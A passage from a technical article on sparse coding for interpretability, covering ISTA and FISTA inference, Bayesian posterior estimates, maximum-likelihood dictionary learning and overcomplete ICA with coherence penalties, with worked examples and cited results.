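s = sign(u) max(|u| − λ, 0)

This operation is soft thresholding. It sets small values to zero and moves the rest towards zero by λ. For overlapping atoms, the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA) alternates soft thresholding with updates of the residual:

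1. Start with s = 0, and let L be the largest eigenvalue of AᵀA.
2. Compute the residual, r = x − As.
3. Take a step that reduces the squared error, u = s + Aᵀr/L.
4. Soft-threshold every entry, s_j = sign(u_j) max(|u_j| − λ/L, 0).
5. Return to line 2 until s stops changing.

Explaining away happens in lines 2 and 3. Once an atom is active, the residual no longer includes its contribution, which lowers the input to every atom that points in a similar direction.

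The step size is 1/L because the curvature of the squared error is at most L in any direction. We can therefore replace the squared error with a simpler quadratic of curvature L that equals it at the current s and is never below it elsewhere. This quadratic has a separate term for each coefficient, so soft thresholding minimizes the quadratic plus the penalty, and the step cannot increase the true objective. Much longer steps can make the algorithm diverge. With atoms of length one, L is at least m/d, so steps get shorter as the dictionary becomes more overcomplete. When L is hard to compute, Beck and Teboulle (2009), in *A Fast Iterative Shrinkage-Thresholding Algorithm for Linear Inverse Problems*, start with a guess and increase it until the quadratic plus the penalty is at least as large as the objective at the new point.

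In the three-atom example, L = 2 and the first pass gives (0.5, 0.7, 0.9). Each of the next passes subtracts only about 0.012 from the first coefficient and 0.016 from the second, and adds 0.02 to the third. The first coefficient reaches zero on pass 42 and the second on pass 46. From then on, the error in the third halves with every pass. Tao and colleagues found that ISTA in general may go through long stretches of constant steps, but that close to the solution the error normally shrinks by a constant factor.

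Beck and Teboulle's faster version, FISTA, adds momentum. It runs lines 2 to 4 from a point slightly beyond the current one,

y = s + ((t − 1)/t′)(s − s_previous), with t′ = (1 + √(1 + 4t²))/2

where t starts at 1 and is replaced by t′ after each pass. The extra cost is negligible. If both algorithms start from zero and s* is the solution, then after k passes the objective exceeds its minimum by at most

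L‖s*‖²/2k for ISTA, and 2L‖s*‖²/(k + 1)² for FISTA

In our example, ISTA needs 3,240 passes to guarantee an excess below 0.001, and FISTA needs 113. Both bounds are pessimistic, but FISTA is also faster in practice. When Beck and Teboulle used both methods to sharpen a blurred photograph, FISTA reached a lower objective after 100 passes than ISTA did after 1,000.

FISTA removes the two wrong atoms from our example by pass 17. Its momentum then carries the third coefficient up to about 1.86, and the coefficient oscillates around 1.8. Each pass multiplies the error by roughly 0.7, compared with 0.5 for ISTA. Tao and colleagues showed that FISTA can be slower than ISTA near the solution, and suggest switching to ISTA towards the end.

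These bounds concern the objective, but interpretability researchers want the coefficients. If only one set of coefficients minimizes the objective, FISTA must converge to it. With duplicate atoms, any division of a coefficient between two identical atoms is equally good, and for years nobody knew whether FISTA would settle on one division or keep moving among them. *The Iterates of Nesterov's Accelerated Algorithm Converge in The Critical Regimes* (Boţ, Fadili and Nguyen, 2025) proved that it settles on one, though this does not make that division meaningful. The proof followed one that Ernest Ryu found, with help from ChatGPT, for a continuous-time version of the underlying method.

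*Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (Yun, Chen and colleagues, 2021) used FISTA to compute coefficients for activations from all layers of BERT with one shared dictionary. It required non-negative coefficients, which changes line 4 to max(u_j − λ/L, 0). One atom responded to the word "left" when it meant "departed". At layer 4, its coefficient alone distinguished the verb from other uses of the word with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 96.5 per cent, about the same as a version of BERT trained for the task. This is one hand-picked word, but it shows that an inferred coefficient can track a meaning closely.

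Solving a separate optimization problem for every activation takes a lot of computation. In *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding*, Gregor and LeCun trained a fixed-depth network to approximate the solution. The network matched the accuracy of a good iterative method with a tenth of the computation. SAEs reduce the computation further by using a single encoder step.

### When better inference helps

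A rough count suggests that solving for the coefficients, rather than reading them out linearly, matters at realistic sizes. According to *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), when k of m features are active, sparse recovery needs on the order of k log(m/k) dimensions, while any linear readout needs on the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k). With a million features and 100 active at once, that is about 920 dimensions for sparse recovery and 20,000 for a linear readout, ignoring constants. Activations in many language models have around 4,000 dimensions, which by this estimate is enough for sparse recovery but not for a linear readout.

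Barin-Pacela and colleagues then tested FISTA on synthetic activations with 50 to 10,000 features, giving it the true dictionary. The average correlation between estimated and true coefficients was at least 0.95, and at least 0.83 on combinations of features held out from the training data. On those held-out combinations, a classifier using the coefficients was about 97 per cent accurate at predicting whether a chosen feature was above half strength. So inference is nearly solved if the dictionary is right and the activations are sparse.

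Iterative inference helps much less when the dictionary is wrong. Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran FISTA on dictionaries learned by SAEs, and it recovered the features barely better than the SAEs' own encoders, because many atoms pointed in the wrong directions. Evidence from real language models is mixed. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) cites experiments on the small model Pythia-160M in which iterative inference made features more selective and generally more effective for steering the model's output.

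Barin-Pacela and colleagues also learned a dictionary of 16,384 atoms for Google's Gemma-2-2B, using FISTA throughout, so FISTA is practical at this size. Classifiers trained on the coefficients averaged 95.8 per cent accuracy on eight text-classification tasks, compared with 94.6 per cent for an SAE and 95.6 per cent for the raw activations. But the gain over the SAE may come as much from the different dictionary as from the inference, and the gain over the raw activations is only 0.2 percentage points.

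### The rest of the posterior

The MAP estimate is only the peak of the posterior, and much of the probability can lie elsewhere. In the noiseless example, the possible answers are (0.6t, 0.8t, 2 − t). Their L1 norm rises only from 2 to 2.8 between t = 0 and t = 2, so with b = 0.5 the answers in between remain fairly probable. Averaging over the whole line gives the posterior mean, about (0.38, 0.51, 1.37). Both estimates reproduce x exactly, but the posterior mean uses all three atoms.

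Posterior sampling draws many coefficient vectors at random, in proportion to their posterior probability. In this example the third coefficient would be below 1 in about 28 per cent of the draws, which shows uncertainty that the MAP estimate of 2 leaves out.

Under a Laplace prior the posterior mean is almost never exactly zero, because the contributions from values above and below zero would have to cancel exactly. For a single atom whose dot product with the activation is 0.1, again with σ² = 0.1 and b = 0.5, soft thresholding returns 0. It does so for every dot product between −0.2 and 0.2, because the absolute value's kink at zero keeps the posterior's peak there. But the posterior is spread around that peak, with about 60 per cent of its probability above zero and 40 per cent below, and its mean is 0.06.

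Seeger (2008), in *Bayesian Inference and Optimal Design for the Sparse Linear Model*, notes that the posterior median is generally not exactly zero either. He considers this reasonable, since finite data should always leave some doubt about a coefficient's exact value. He thinks a sparse prior should separate a few large coefficients from many that are probably close to zero. Someone who wants a short list of active features will still prefer the MAP estimate. But a zero in the MAP estimate means only that the feature did not improve the fit enough to offset its penalty, which is weaker than evidence that the feature is absent.

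The difference matters most when atoms overlap strongly, as they do here, or when a decision depends on how uncertain we are. Seeger's main application was choosing the next experiment in a study of how genes regulate one another, where the best choice is the one expected to reduce the uncertainty most. A Gaussian prior is of little use for this, because the uncertainty it gives does not depend on the measured responses. For activations, it would give the same uncertainty about the coefficients for every x. Uncertainty also matters for learning the dictionary, since the likelihood of an activation depends on all the coefficient vectors that could have produced it.

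Computing the full posterior is harder than finding its peak. Markov chain Monte Carlo, the standard sampling method, makes a long series of small random changes to the coefficients and can take very long with thousands of atoms. Seeger instead used expectation propagation, which fits a Gaussian to the posterior and is much faster. He found that standard expectation propagation was unworkable in the overcomplete case, where there are more coefficients than measurements, but that a modified version was stable.

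A Laplace prior gives zero probability to a coefficient being exactly zero, so even an exact posterior can overstate the uncertainty when most features are absent. In the noiseless example, a prior that allowed exact zeros would lead to a posterior with all its probability on (0, 0, 2), because two or more independent features would almost never combine to give a point exactly on the line of a3. Ročková (2023) proved a related result, about predicting new data from a sparse signal in noise, in *Adaptive Bayesian Predictive Inference for Sparse High-dimensional Regression*. Predictions averaged over the posterior cannot reach the best possible rate of accuracy under a plain Laplace prior, but they can under a mixture prior with a Laplace component.

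## How is the dictionary learned by maximum likelihood?

In the last section, we treated the dictionary as known. To learn it, we look for the matrix A that makes the recorded activations most probable. We do not know the coefficients either, so we average this probability over them.

### The marginal likelihood

For one activation the average is

p(x | A) = ∫ p(x | A, s) p(s) ds

with the integral running over all values of the m coefficients. The first factor is large when the coefficients reconstruct x well, and the second is the prior. Statisticians call p(x | A) the marginal likelihood. The maximum-likelihood dictionary maximises the average of log p(x | A) over all activations.

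Lewicki and Olshausen also interpret this quantity as a measure of code length. An efficient code uses fewer bits for more probable data. Apart from a term for the precision, −log₂ p(x | A) is the number of bits that the best code based on the model would use for x. Different kinds of dictionaries can therefore be compared in bits.

For a square dictionary without noise, only s = A⁻¹x reproduces x, and the integral reduces to

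log p(x | A) = log p(A⁻¹x) − log |det A|

where the p on the right is the prior. The determinant is the factor by which A stretches volumes. Spreading the same probability over a larger volume lowers the density, so longer atoms carry a cost. Olshausen showed that Bell and Sejnowski's algorithm for complete ICA maximises exactly this expression.

When m exceeds d, every exact reconstruction contributes to the integral. For x = (1.2, 1.6) in the three-atom example, these reconstructions form the line (0.6t, 0.8t, 2 − t). With b = 0.5 and no noise, we can do the integral by hand because the L1 norm has a constant slope on each of three stretches of the line (t below 0, between 0 and 2, and above 2). Adding the three pieces gives p(x | A) = 0.0229. With 1,536 atoms for GPT-2 Small, the exact reconstructions form a 768-dimensional space, which the coefficients' sign changes divide into more than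 10⁴⁶² pieces. With noise, inexact reconstructions also contribute. According to *Learning Sparse Codes with Entropy-Based ELBOs* (Velychko, Damm and colleagues, 2023), nobody had reported an analytical solution for the model with a Laplace prior and Gaussian noise.

The gradient of the log likelihood is at least easy to write down:

(1/σ²) E[(x − As)sᵀ]

Here E is the average over the posterior of s for the given activation. It can be estimated by drawing samples from the posterior, but this is slow. The methods below replace the posterior with something simpler.

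### Keeping only the peak

Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, used the most drastic replacement. They evaluated the gradient at the MAP estimate ŝ alone. With the residual r = x − Aŝ, the update is

ΔA ∝ rŝᵀ

so atom j moves in the direction of the residual, by an amount proportional to its coefficient. Training alternates between solving for the coefficients of a batch with A fixed and taking a small step in A. Both halves lower the same lasso objective.

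Unless the length of the atoms is constrained, this rule makes them grow without limit, because longer atoms allow smaller coefficients and so a lower penalty, as in an SAE. In the running example with λ = 0.2, the residual lies along the third atom, which already points in the right direction, so the update only makes that atom longer. If all three atoms become ten times as long, the minimum of the objective falls from 0.38 to 0.04, and if they become a hundred times as long, it falls to 0.004.

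The exact likelihood does not have this loophole. In the noiseless version of the example, making the atoms ten times longer lowers p(x | A) from 0.0229 to 0.0038, because the model spreads its probability over a hundred times the area. The peak of the integrand does not reflect this spreading. Olshausen and Field therefore had to control the atoms' length separately by rescaling them until the coefficients had the variance set by the prior. Olshausen called the need for normalisation "rather ad hoc".

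Velychko and colleagues point out that keeping only the peak also makes it impossible to learn the noise level and the sparsity separately. Olshausen expected that adapting the prior would cause trouble too, because training would be biased towards a broad, uninformative prior, which allows perfect reconstruction of every activation.

Olshausen justified the approximation by assuming that the noise is small, so the peak should dominate the integral. This argument is incomplete when there are more atoms than dimensions, because low noise narrows the posterior only in directions that change the reconstruction. Along the null space of A, the posterior stays as wide as the prior allows, however small the noise. Lewicki and Sejnowski reported that Olshausen and Field's algorithm tended to break down when the noise was low or the dictionary highly overcomplete.

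### Lewicki and Sejnowski's method

Lewicki and Sejnowski kept the MAP estimate but added an estimate of the width of the posterior around it. In one dimension, the area under a narrow peak is roughly its height times its width, and the width is proportional to one over the square root of the curvature. The same idea in m dimensions gives

log p(x | A) ≈ const − ‖x − Aŝ‖²/2σ² + log p(ŝ) − ½ log det H

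The matrix H holds the curvature of the negative log posterior at ŝ. It has m rows and columns and equals

H = AᵀA/σ² + B

where B is diagonal and its entry B_jj is minus the second derivative of log p(s_j) at ŝ_j. In effect, the formula replaces the posterior with a Gaussian that has mean ŝ and covariance H⁻¹.

Statisticians call this the Laplace approximation. It approximates integrals by fitting a Gaussian, and it works with any smooth prior. It is different from the Laplace prior, though both are named after Pierre-Simon Laplace.

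The absolute value in the log prior has a second derivative of zero everywhere except at zero, where the second derivative does not exist. If we ignore that point, B vanishes and H is just AᵀA/σ², whose rank is at most d. Because an overcomplete dictionary has more than d coefficients, the determinant of H is then zero and the formula breaks down. Lewicki and Sejnowski avoided this by replacing the slope of the log prior, −sign(s_j)/b, with the smooth function −tanh(βs_j)/b for a large number β. This makes B_jj equal to β/b when a coefficient is zero and almost 0 when it is large.

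The next step is to differentiate with respect to A. A small change in A also shifts ŝ, but ŝ already maximises the fit and the prior together, so to first order this shift has no effect on them. Those two terms contribute rŝᵀ/σ², which is Olshausen and Field's rule. The log determinant contributes −AH⁻¹/σ². Together they give

ΔA ∝ rŝᵀ − AH⁻¹

The second term stops the growth. If a coefficient is uncertain, a long atom turns that uncertainty into a large reconstruction error, so AH⁻¹ shortens the atom.

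H also changes when ŝ shifts. Lewicki and Olshausen dropped the resulting terms, conjecturing that they are unrelated to the volume of the posterior, and found that learning became more stable. A Gaussian approximation also supports dropping them. If we average (x − As)sᵀ, the expression in the exact gradient, over a Gaussian with mean ŝ and covariance H⁻¹, we get rŝᵀ − AH⁻¹ without the dropped terms.

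Computing H⁻¹ for every activation is expensive, so the last step removes it. Multiplying the update by AAᵀ changes its direction, but it still points uphill. At the MAP estimate, the optimality condition says that Aᵀr/σ² = −z, where z_j is the slope of log p(s_j) at ŝ_j. The update becomes −A(zŝᵀ + AᵀAH⁻¹/σ²). When the noise is low, AᵀA/σ² dominates H, and Lewicki and Sejnowski replaced AᵀAH⁻¹/σ² with the identity matrix I. Their final rule is

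ΔA ∝ −A(zŝᵀ + I)

The learning rule for A contains no matrix inverse. For a square A, it is similar to a standard learning rule for complete ICA, except that ŝ comes from solving an optimisation problem instead of multiplying x by A⁻¹.

Writing the rule out for a single atom makes it easier to interpret. For the Laplace prior, z_j is −sign(ŝ_j)/b, and the average change in atom j is proportional to

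(E|ŝ_j|/b − 1) a_j + Σ_{k≠j} (E[ŝ_j sign(ŝ_k)]/b) a_k

where E now stands for the average over activations. The first term lengthens the atom if its coefficient is larger on average than the prior predicts, and shortens it if the coefficient is smaller. The second turns the atom as long as its coefficient is correlated with the signs of the others. Learning stops when the sizes match the prior and these correlations have gone, which is a weak form of the independence that ICA assumes.

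Replacing AᵀAH⁻¹/σ² with the identity is the weakest step. The product has rank at most d, so it cannot equal the m × m identity when m > d. Lewicki and Olshausen write that the replacement works well in many cases but can fail. They give a more robust approximation based on the eigenvectors of AᵀA, which requires computation that includes one term per batch that grows as m³.

### Bounds on the integral

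A Gaussian fitted at the peak can give a likelihood that is too high or too low, and there is no easy way to tell which. Variational methods maximise a quantity that is guaranteed to lie below the true log likelihood. For any probability distribution q over the coefficients,

log p(x | A) ≥ E_q[log p(x | A, s) + log p(s)] + entropy of q

with equality when q is the posterior. Olshausen noted in 1996 that keeping only the peak amounts to choosing an infinitely narrow q. Its entropy is minus infinity, so the bound is useless as an estimate of the likelihood. If q instead gives each coefficient a variance τ_j², the expected squared error gains the term Σ τ_j²‖a_j‖², which penalises long atoms. In a preliminary test, Olshausen found no significant difference in the learned dictionary, although he still kept the atoms normalised.

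Girolami (2001), in *A Variational Method for Learning Sparse and Overcomplete Representations*, put the bound on the prior instead. Palmer, Kreutz-Delgado and colleagues, in *Variational EM Algorithms for Non-Gaussian Latent Variable Models*, set out the mathematics in general form. For the Laplace prior it starts from an elementary inequality, which holds for every positive number w:

|s| ≤ s²/2w + w/2

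The two sides are equal when w = |s|. It follows that

exp(−|s|/b) ≥ exp(−w/2b) exp(−s²/2bw)

As a function of s, the right side is a scaled Gaussian curve that touches the Laplace curve at s = w and s = −w and lies below it everywhere else. If we replace the prior of every coefficient with such a curve, the whole integrand becomes Gaussian and the integral has a solution:

p(x | A) ≥ K N(x; 0, AWAᵀ + σ²I)

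Here W is diagonal with entries bw_j, N(x; 0, C) is the density at x of a Gaussian with mean zero and covariance C, and K contains the factors that depend on the w_j but not on A. We can choose the w_j separately for each activation to maximize the bound. In the noiseless running example, the best choice gives a bound of 0.0125, a little over half the exact value of 0.0229.

Girolami maximised the bound with expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between estimating the hidden quantities and refitting the parameters. One round has three steps:

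1. For each activation, compute the mean μ = WAᵀ(AWAᵀ + σ²I)⁻¹x and the covariance C = W − WAᵀ(AWAᵀ + σ²I)⁻¹AW of the approximate posterior.
2. Set each w_j to √(μ_j² + C_jj), the typical size of the coefficient under that posterior.
3. Replace the dictionary with A = E[xμᵀ] (E[μμᵀ + C])⁻¹, where E is the average over activations.

The third step is a linear regression of the activations on their coefficients that allows for uncertainty in the coefficients. The method needs no step size, and a round can never lower the bound. But the first step inverts a d × d matrix for every activation, which for GPT-2 Small means a million inversions of a 768 × 768 matrix per round. Olshausen remarked that, for such bounds in general, the location of the maximum matters, not its height, and this bound may peak at a different dictionary from the likelihood.

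Palmer and colleagues show that the same construction works for any prior where −log p(s) is a concave function of s². These priors include densities proportional to exp(−|s|^p) for any p up to 2, and Student's t distribution. If p is below 1, the penalty is concave in the size of the coefficient, so each further unit of size adds less to the penalty than the one before.

To find a MAP estimate under such a prior, one repeats

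s ← WAᵀ(AWAᵀ + σ²I)⁻¹x, with W_jj = |s_j|^(2−p)/p

A small coefficient receives a small weight, which makes it smaller still in the next pass, until only a few large coefficients remain. Signal processing researchers call this family of algorithms FOCUSS. In 2003 Kenneth Kreutz-Delgado and colleagues used it to learn dictionaries, alternating FOCUSS passes with updates of A. Because this method also keeps only the peak of the posterior, they had to hold the size of the dictionary fixed. With concave penalties, unlike the L1 penalty, the coefficients can settle in a local optimum. For example, a coefficient that reaches zero has zero weight in the formula, so it stays at zero.

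Velychko and colleagues returned to the Laplace prior and derived a bound that needs neither sampling nor numerical integration. They fixed the atoms at length one, gave each coefficient its own scale b_j, and used a Gaussian q for each activation. The best b_j is then the average size of coefficient j under q, and the best σ² is the average expected squared error per dimension. After substituting both, the bound is simply

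average entropy of q − Σ log(2eb_j) − (d/2) log(2πeσ²)

where e is the base of natural logarithms. The last two terms are the entropies of the prior and of the noise. So this method learns the noise level and the sparsity of every coefficient from the data, which MAP training cannot do. Velychko and colleagues describe their contribution as mainly theoretical.

### Experiments on synthetic data, speech and images

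Lewicki and Sejnowski first checked whether their rule could recover a known dictionary. They tested it on mixtures of three sources in two channels and of four sources in two channels. They drew the coefficients from an exponential distribution with mean 1, and got identical results with a Laplace distribution, which allows both signs. Training started from random atoms, used batches of 200 points and solved a linear programme for each point. It usually converged in fewer than 20 steps. In every case the learned atoms had the right directions.

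The lengths of the learned atoms were less accurate, which Lewicki and Sejnowski thought might be due to the approximation of the likelihood. The approximation could have this effect because linear programming never returns coefficients with a larger L1 norm than the true ones. The estimated coefficients therefore tend to be too small for the prior, and the learning rule shortens the atoms to compensate.

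This experiment also involved separating more sources than mixtures, but only the mixing directions were recovered reliably. Lewicki and Sejnowski caution that true separation is limited because projecting three or four sources onto two channels loses information.

To test the method on real data, they used ten sentences from one speaker, cut into segments of 64 samples (8 milliseconds). They learned 128 atoms, starting from an overcomplete set of Fourier waves. After training, many atoms had several frequency peaks or covered a broad band, unlike the pure tones they started from. The learned dictionary needed 2.19 bits per sample, compared with 3.86 for the Fourier dictionary of the same size. This large reduction shows the benefit of learning the atoms, but it doesn't test whether having more atoms helps, because both dictionaries were overcomplete.

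Lewicki and Olshausen made that second comparison on whitened photographs of nature in Alaska. They learned a complete dictionary of 144 atoms and an overcomplete one of 288 from patches of 12 × 12 pixels. Nearly all the atoms were small, oriented, striped patches. Standard Gabor functions (waves that fade out with distance from a centre) fitted them with an error of 8 per cent of their variance. The larger dictionary covered positions, orientations and stripe widths more densely.

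They measured coding cost on smaller patches of 8 × 8 pixels, in two ways. One estimate uses the approximate marginal likelihood. The other rounds the coefficients to the required precision and computes their entropy, which is the cost of a simple code but leaves out any cost of misfit. Some of their results, in bits per pixel:

| Dictionary | Atoms | Estimate from likelihood | Estimate from coefficients |
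|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, complete | 64 | 4.69 | 4.11 |
| Standard ICA | 64 | 4.80 | 4.71 |
| PCA | 64 | 5.43 | 5.22 |
| Fourier | 64 | 5.48 | 5.34 |
| Learned, overcomplete | 128 | 6.28 | 6.81 |
| Fourier, overcomplete | 128 | 7.35 | 7.89 |

Among dictionaries of equal size, the learned one did best. But doubling the number of atoms made the code longer. In the second column, this happened because there were twice as many coefficients to send, while the bits per coefficient fell only from 4.11 to about 3.4. Lewicki and Olshausen suspected that the independence assumption also contributed, since it becomes less accurate as atoms are added.

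The first column is harder to trust. A model with 128 atoms can always match the exact likelihood of one with 64 by giving the extra 64 atoms a length of zero. Apart from overfitting, the best overcomplete dictionary should therefore need no more than 4.69 bits. The value of 6.28 suggests a poor optimum, a poor approximation of the integral, or both. The Gaussian approximation could explain much of the gap. For an atom of length zero, the integral over its coefficient should be exactly 1, but with β = 10/b, for example, the approximation gives about 0.37, which adds 1.4 bits for each such atom.

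Lewicki and Olshausen checked their estimates on artificial images of independent pixels with Laplace-distributed brightness. The dictionary of single pixels, which had generated the data, came out best, and its two estimates agreed to within 0.02 bits. That check covered only complete dictionaries, for which the integral is much easier. Using concave penalties, Kreutz-Delgado and colleagues later reported the opposite result for natural images. Their overcomplete dictionaries gave both fewer bits per pixel and lower error than complete ones. The early experiments therefore don't settle whether overcomplete dictionaries shorten codes for natural images.

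### Local optima and unused atoms

With A fixed, the lasso problem for the coefficients is convex, but the problem of learning A is not. Reordering the atoms or flipping their signs leaves the likelihood unchanged, but averaging two of these equivalent dictionaries usually gives a bad one. The likelihood therefore has many separate peaks of equal height. These peaks give equally good dictionaries, but there can also be lower peaks, and gradient steps can end on one of those instead.

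The starting point can affect which local maximum the learning reaches. Lewicki and Olshausen started from blobs spread evenly over the patch, and found that random starting points led to similar dictionaries, but more slowly. This is encouraging, but their dictionaries had at most 288 atoms and their data were image patches, for which good starting points are easy to guess. Nobody has a comparable starting point for the activations of a language model.

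Training can also get stuck with duplicate atoms. If two atoms are identical and the solver splits their coefficient evenly between them, both receive the same update and stay identical, so one of them is wasted.

Atoms that drop out of use cause a similar loss. If an atom's MAP coefficient is zero for every activation, Olshausen and Field's update for it is also zero, so it doesn't change. Under Lewicki and Sejnowski's final rule, such an atom shrinks by a fixed proportion at every step. As it shrinks, it needs a larger coefficient to make the same contribution, so the L1 penalty makes it less likely to be used again. The exact gradient would reduce this problem because it averages over the posterior, where the coefficient is sometimes nonzero. Very short atoms can be suspect even when they are in use. The shortest ones in the image experiments looked like checkerboards, which Lewicki and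 Olshausen thought might reflect an attempt to model faint noise.

The assumed noise level can also affect the learned dictionary. Lewicki and Olshausen set σ² to 1/3000, whereas Olshausen and Field had used about 1/100. The two dictionaries differed in how their atoms were distributed over coarse and fine patterns, and Lewicki and Olshausen named the noise level and the prior as possible causes.

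One general remedy for poor optima is annealing, which starts with an easier version of the objective and moves gradually to the real one. Velychko and colleagues found that a form of annealing based on their entropy terms improved learning. Even with annealing, the main computational burden is solving for the coefficients again whenever the dictionary changes. Training on the 12 × 12 patches took Lewicki and Olshausen about 12 hours on a 200-megahertz processor, with five to ten optimisation steps for each patch.

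## Can features be found without solving for the coefficients?

The methods described so far spend most of their computation solving an optimisation problem for every activation. Complete ICA avoids this by computing each coefficient with a single dot product, and a second family of overcomplete methods also uses dot products. These methods learn m filters w_1, …, w_m, each a vector with d entries, chosen so that their outputs w_jᵀx are usually near zero and occasionally large.

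### Why the filters need something to keep them apart

For whitened activations, we can write complete ICA as

minimise Σ E[g(w_jᵀx)] subject to WWᵀ = I

The filters are the rows of W, and g is a smooth version of the absolute value, such as log cosh. The constraint requires the filters to be perpendicular and have length one, so no W satisfies it if m is larger than d. The maximum-likelihood version of complete ICA also fails in this case, because it uses the determinant of W, which is defined only when W is square.

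Simply dropping the constraint doesn't work. If the filters can have any length, the minimum is at W = 0. If we fix their length at one, the objective is a sum of separate terms, one per filter, and every filter has the same best direction, so the global minimum is m copies of one filter. Sparse coding discourages such duplicates through explaining away, which doesn't happen when the filters are independent.

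The first replacements relaxed the constraint. Hyvärinen, Cristescu and Oja (1999), in *A fast algorithm for estimating overcomplete ICA bases for image windows*, decorrelated the filters only partially, because a high-dimensional space has room for many nearly perpendicular vectors. Hyvärinen and Inki (2002), in *Estimating Overcomplete Independent Component Bases for Image Windows*, used the same fact to define a prior on the dictionary, assuming that its atoms point in random directions and are therefore nearly perpendicular.

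### Reconstruction ICA

In 2011 Le, Karpenko and colleagues, in *ICA with Reconstruction Cost for Efficient Overcomplete Feature Learning*, replaced the constraint with a reconstruction error:

minimise E[ ‖x − WᵀWx‖² + λ Σ g(w_jᵀx) ]

Here Wx is the list of m filter outputs. Multiplying it by Wᵀ adds up the filters, each weighted by its own output, so every filter also serves as an atom and A = Wᵀ. The first term is therefore the squared reconstruction error. The second is an L1-type penalty on the outputs, with log cosh in place of the absolute value. (Le and colleagues put the weight on the first term instead, so their λ corresponds to 1/λ here.)

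This is an autoencoder with tied weights, meaning the same matrix encodes and decodes. We get it from the SAE objective by setting A = Wᵀ and W_enc = W, removing the offsets and the ReLU, and smoothing the absolute value. We also get it from sparse coding by fixing the coefficients at Wx instead of solving for them.

Le and colleagues proved that the reconstruction error is a soft version of the old constraint, WWᵀ = I. If the activations are white, the average of ‖(WᵀW − I)x‖² equals the sum of the squared entries of WᵀW − I. Expanding the squares shows that the corresponding sum for WWᵀ − I is larger by exactly m − d, whatever the filters are, so the same filters minimise both. With at most d filters, letting λ shrink to zero gives ordinary ICA. With more than d, the sum for WWᵀ − I can never fall below m − d, so the filters can only approximate the constraint.

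The main practical gain from reconstruction ICA was speed. On 20,000 image patches of 16 × 16 pixels, it learned six times as many filters as dimensions in about an hour, while score matching, an older method that fits the slope of the log density, took about two days. Reconstruction ICA also learned clean filters from raw images, whereas complete ICA, which needs exact whitening, learned noisy ones. In a ten-class image-classification test, overcomplete features from reconstruction ICA were more useful than complete ICA features. The best accuracy was 52.9 per cent, compared with 51.5 per cent for the best earlier result, a difference within the error bars.

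Le and colleagues noticed that some filters can shrink to zero under this objective, because d filters are enough to reconstruct the activations. They prevented this by adding a constraint that each filter have length one, but filters can still be duplicates of one another.

### A penalty that duplicates satisfy

Two perpendicular filters of length one reconstruct any x in the plane exactly. If the filters are (1, 0), (0, 1), and the same pair turned by an angle θ, the two pairs together give 2x for every θ. The reconstruction penalty is therefore the same at every angle, including θ = 0, where the second pair duplicates the first and the coherence is one.

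The reconstruction depends on the filters only through WᵀW, so it determines them only up to a rotation, as PCA does on white data. *σ-PCA* (Kanavati, Katsnith and Tsuneki, 2023) discusses the same problem for linear autoencoders in general.

The sparsity term does depend on the directions, but here it worsens the problem because it tends to make filters duplicate each other. For white activations and four unit-length filters in the plane, the reconstruction error is smallest exactly when the filters form two perpendicular pairs. If λ is small, the sparsity term then rotates each pair to the angle at which its outputs are sparsest. Both pairs are fitted to the same data, so they normally end up at the same angle, and the four filters are two copies of the complete ICA solution.

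*Learning overcomplete, low coherence dictionaries with linear inference* (Livezey, Bujan and Sommer, 2018) proved that this problem is general. For white activations and filters of length one, the reconstruction error amounts to the sum of squared cosines between different filters, which the paper calls the L2 cost. If m is a multiple of d, repeating a set of d perpendicular filters m/d times gives a global minimum of this cost. Rotating one copy against the others leaves the cost unchanged, so dictionaries with and without duplicates belong to one connected set of equally good minima.

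### Costs that separate the filters

Livezey and colleagues proposed two replacements for the L2 cost. The L4 cost raises each cosine to the fourth power instead of squaring it. The Coulomb cost is based on the energy of charged particles that repel each other on a sphere, and adds up 1/√(1 − c²) − 1, where c is the cosine between two filters. They compared both with the random prior cost, which adds up −log(1 − c²) and comes from Hyvärinen and Inki's assumption about random directions. For the four filters in the plane, counting each pair twice, the costs are:

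| Angle θ | Coherence | L2 | L4 | Coulomb | Random prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 4 | 4 | infinite | infinite |
| 22.5° | 0.92 | 4 | 3 | 6.8 | 8.3 |
| 45° | 0.71 | 4 | 2 | 3.3 | 5.5 |

Every cost function except L2 decreases as the duplicates move apart. Under the L4 cost function, the duplicated dictionary is a saddle point, so a small disturbance is enough to let training move away from it.

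For a small cosine c, the Coulomb cost is approximately c²/2 and the random prior cost approximately c². Like the L2 cost, these quadratic terms push nearly perpendicular pairs even closer to 90°, which makes the angles between other pairs smaller. Livezey and colleagues therefore also tried "flattened" versions with the quadratic term subtracted, which the L4 cost doesn't need because it has no quadratic term.

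They first minimised each cost without any data, for 64 filters in 32 dimensions. When the filters started as two copies of a perpendicular basis with a little noise added, the L2 cost left the near-duplicates in place, while the other costs separated them. From random starts, L4 gave the lowest coherence. When they varied the number of filters, L4 and the flattened costs consistently did best. The original Coulomb and random prior costs did about as poorly as L2 when there were fewer than 1.5 times as many filters as dimensions, and about as well as L4 when there were more than twice as many.

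No cost reached the theoretical minimum, known as the Welch bound:

coherence ≥ √((m − d)/(d(m − 1)))

For 64 filters in 32 dimensions this is 0.126, an angle of about 83°. But low coherence is desirable only up to a point, because a penalty that pushes all filters apart will distort a network's features if their true directions overlap strongly. Ideally, the penalty would only prevent duplicate filters, and the data would determine the rest.

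### Tests against sparse coding

Livezey and colleagues next tested whether the filters could recover a known dictionary. They generated 32-dimensional activations, each with exactly k non-zero coefficients drawn from a Laplace distribution. They trained each method from ten random starts and over a range of λ values. They then matched the learned filters to the true atoms and measured error as the median angle between matched pairs, scaled so that 0 means perfect recovery and 1 means chance. The baseline was sparse coding, with coefficients computed by FISTA.

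With 64 atoms and 12 of them active, every method worked well at its best λ, though the L2 cost and score matching were slightly worse than the rest. As λ moved away from its best value, the accuracy of the filter methods declined gradually, while sparse coding's dropped abruptly.

The methods began to differ when the problem got harder. With 12 atoms active, the L2 cost failed earlier than the other coherence costs as the total number of atoms grew, and score matching also worked only over a narrow range. The remaining costs performed nearly identically. They began to fail beyond about twice as many atoms as dimensions, while sparse coding continued to recover the dictionary. Better coherence control therefore extends the range over which linear filters work, but only modestly.

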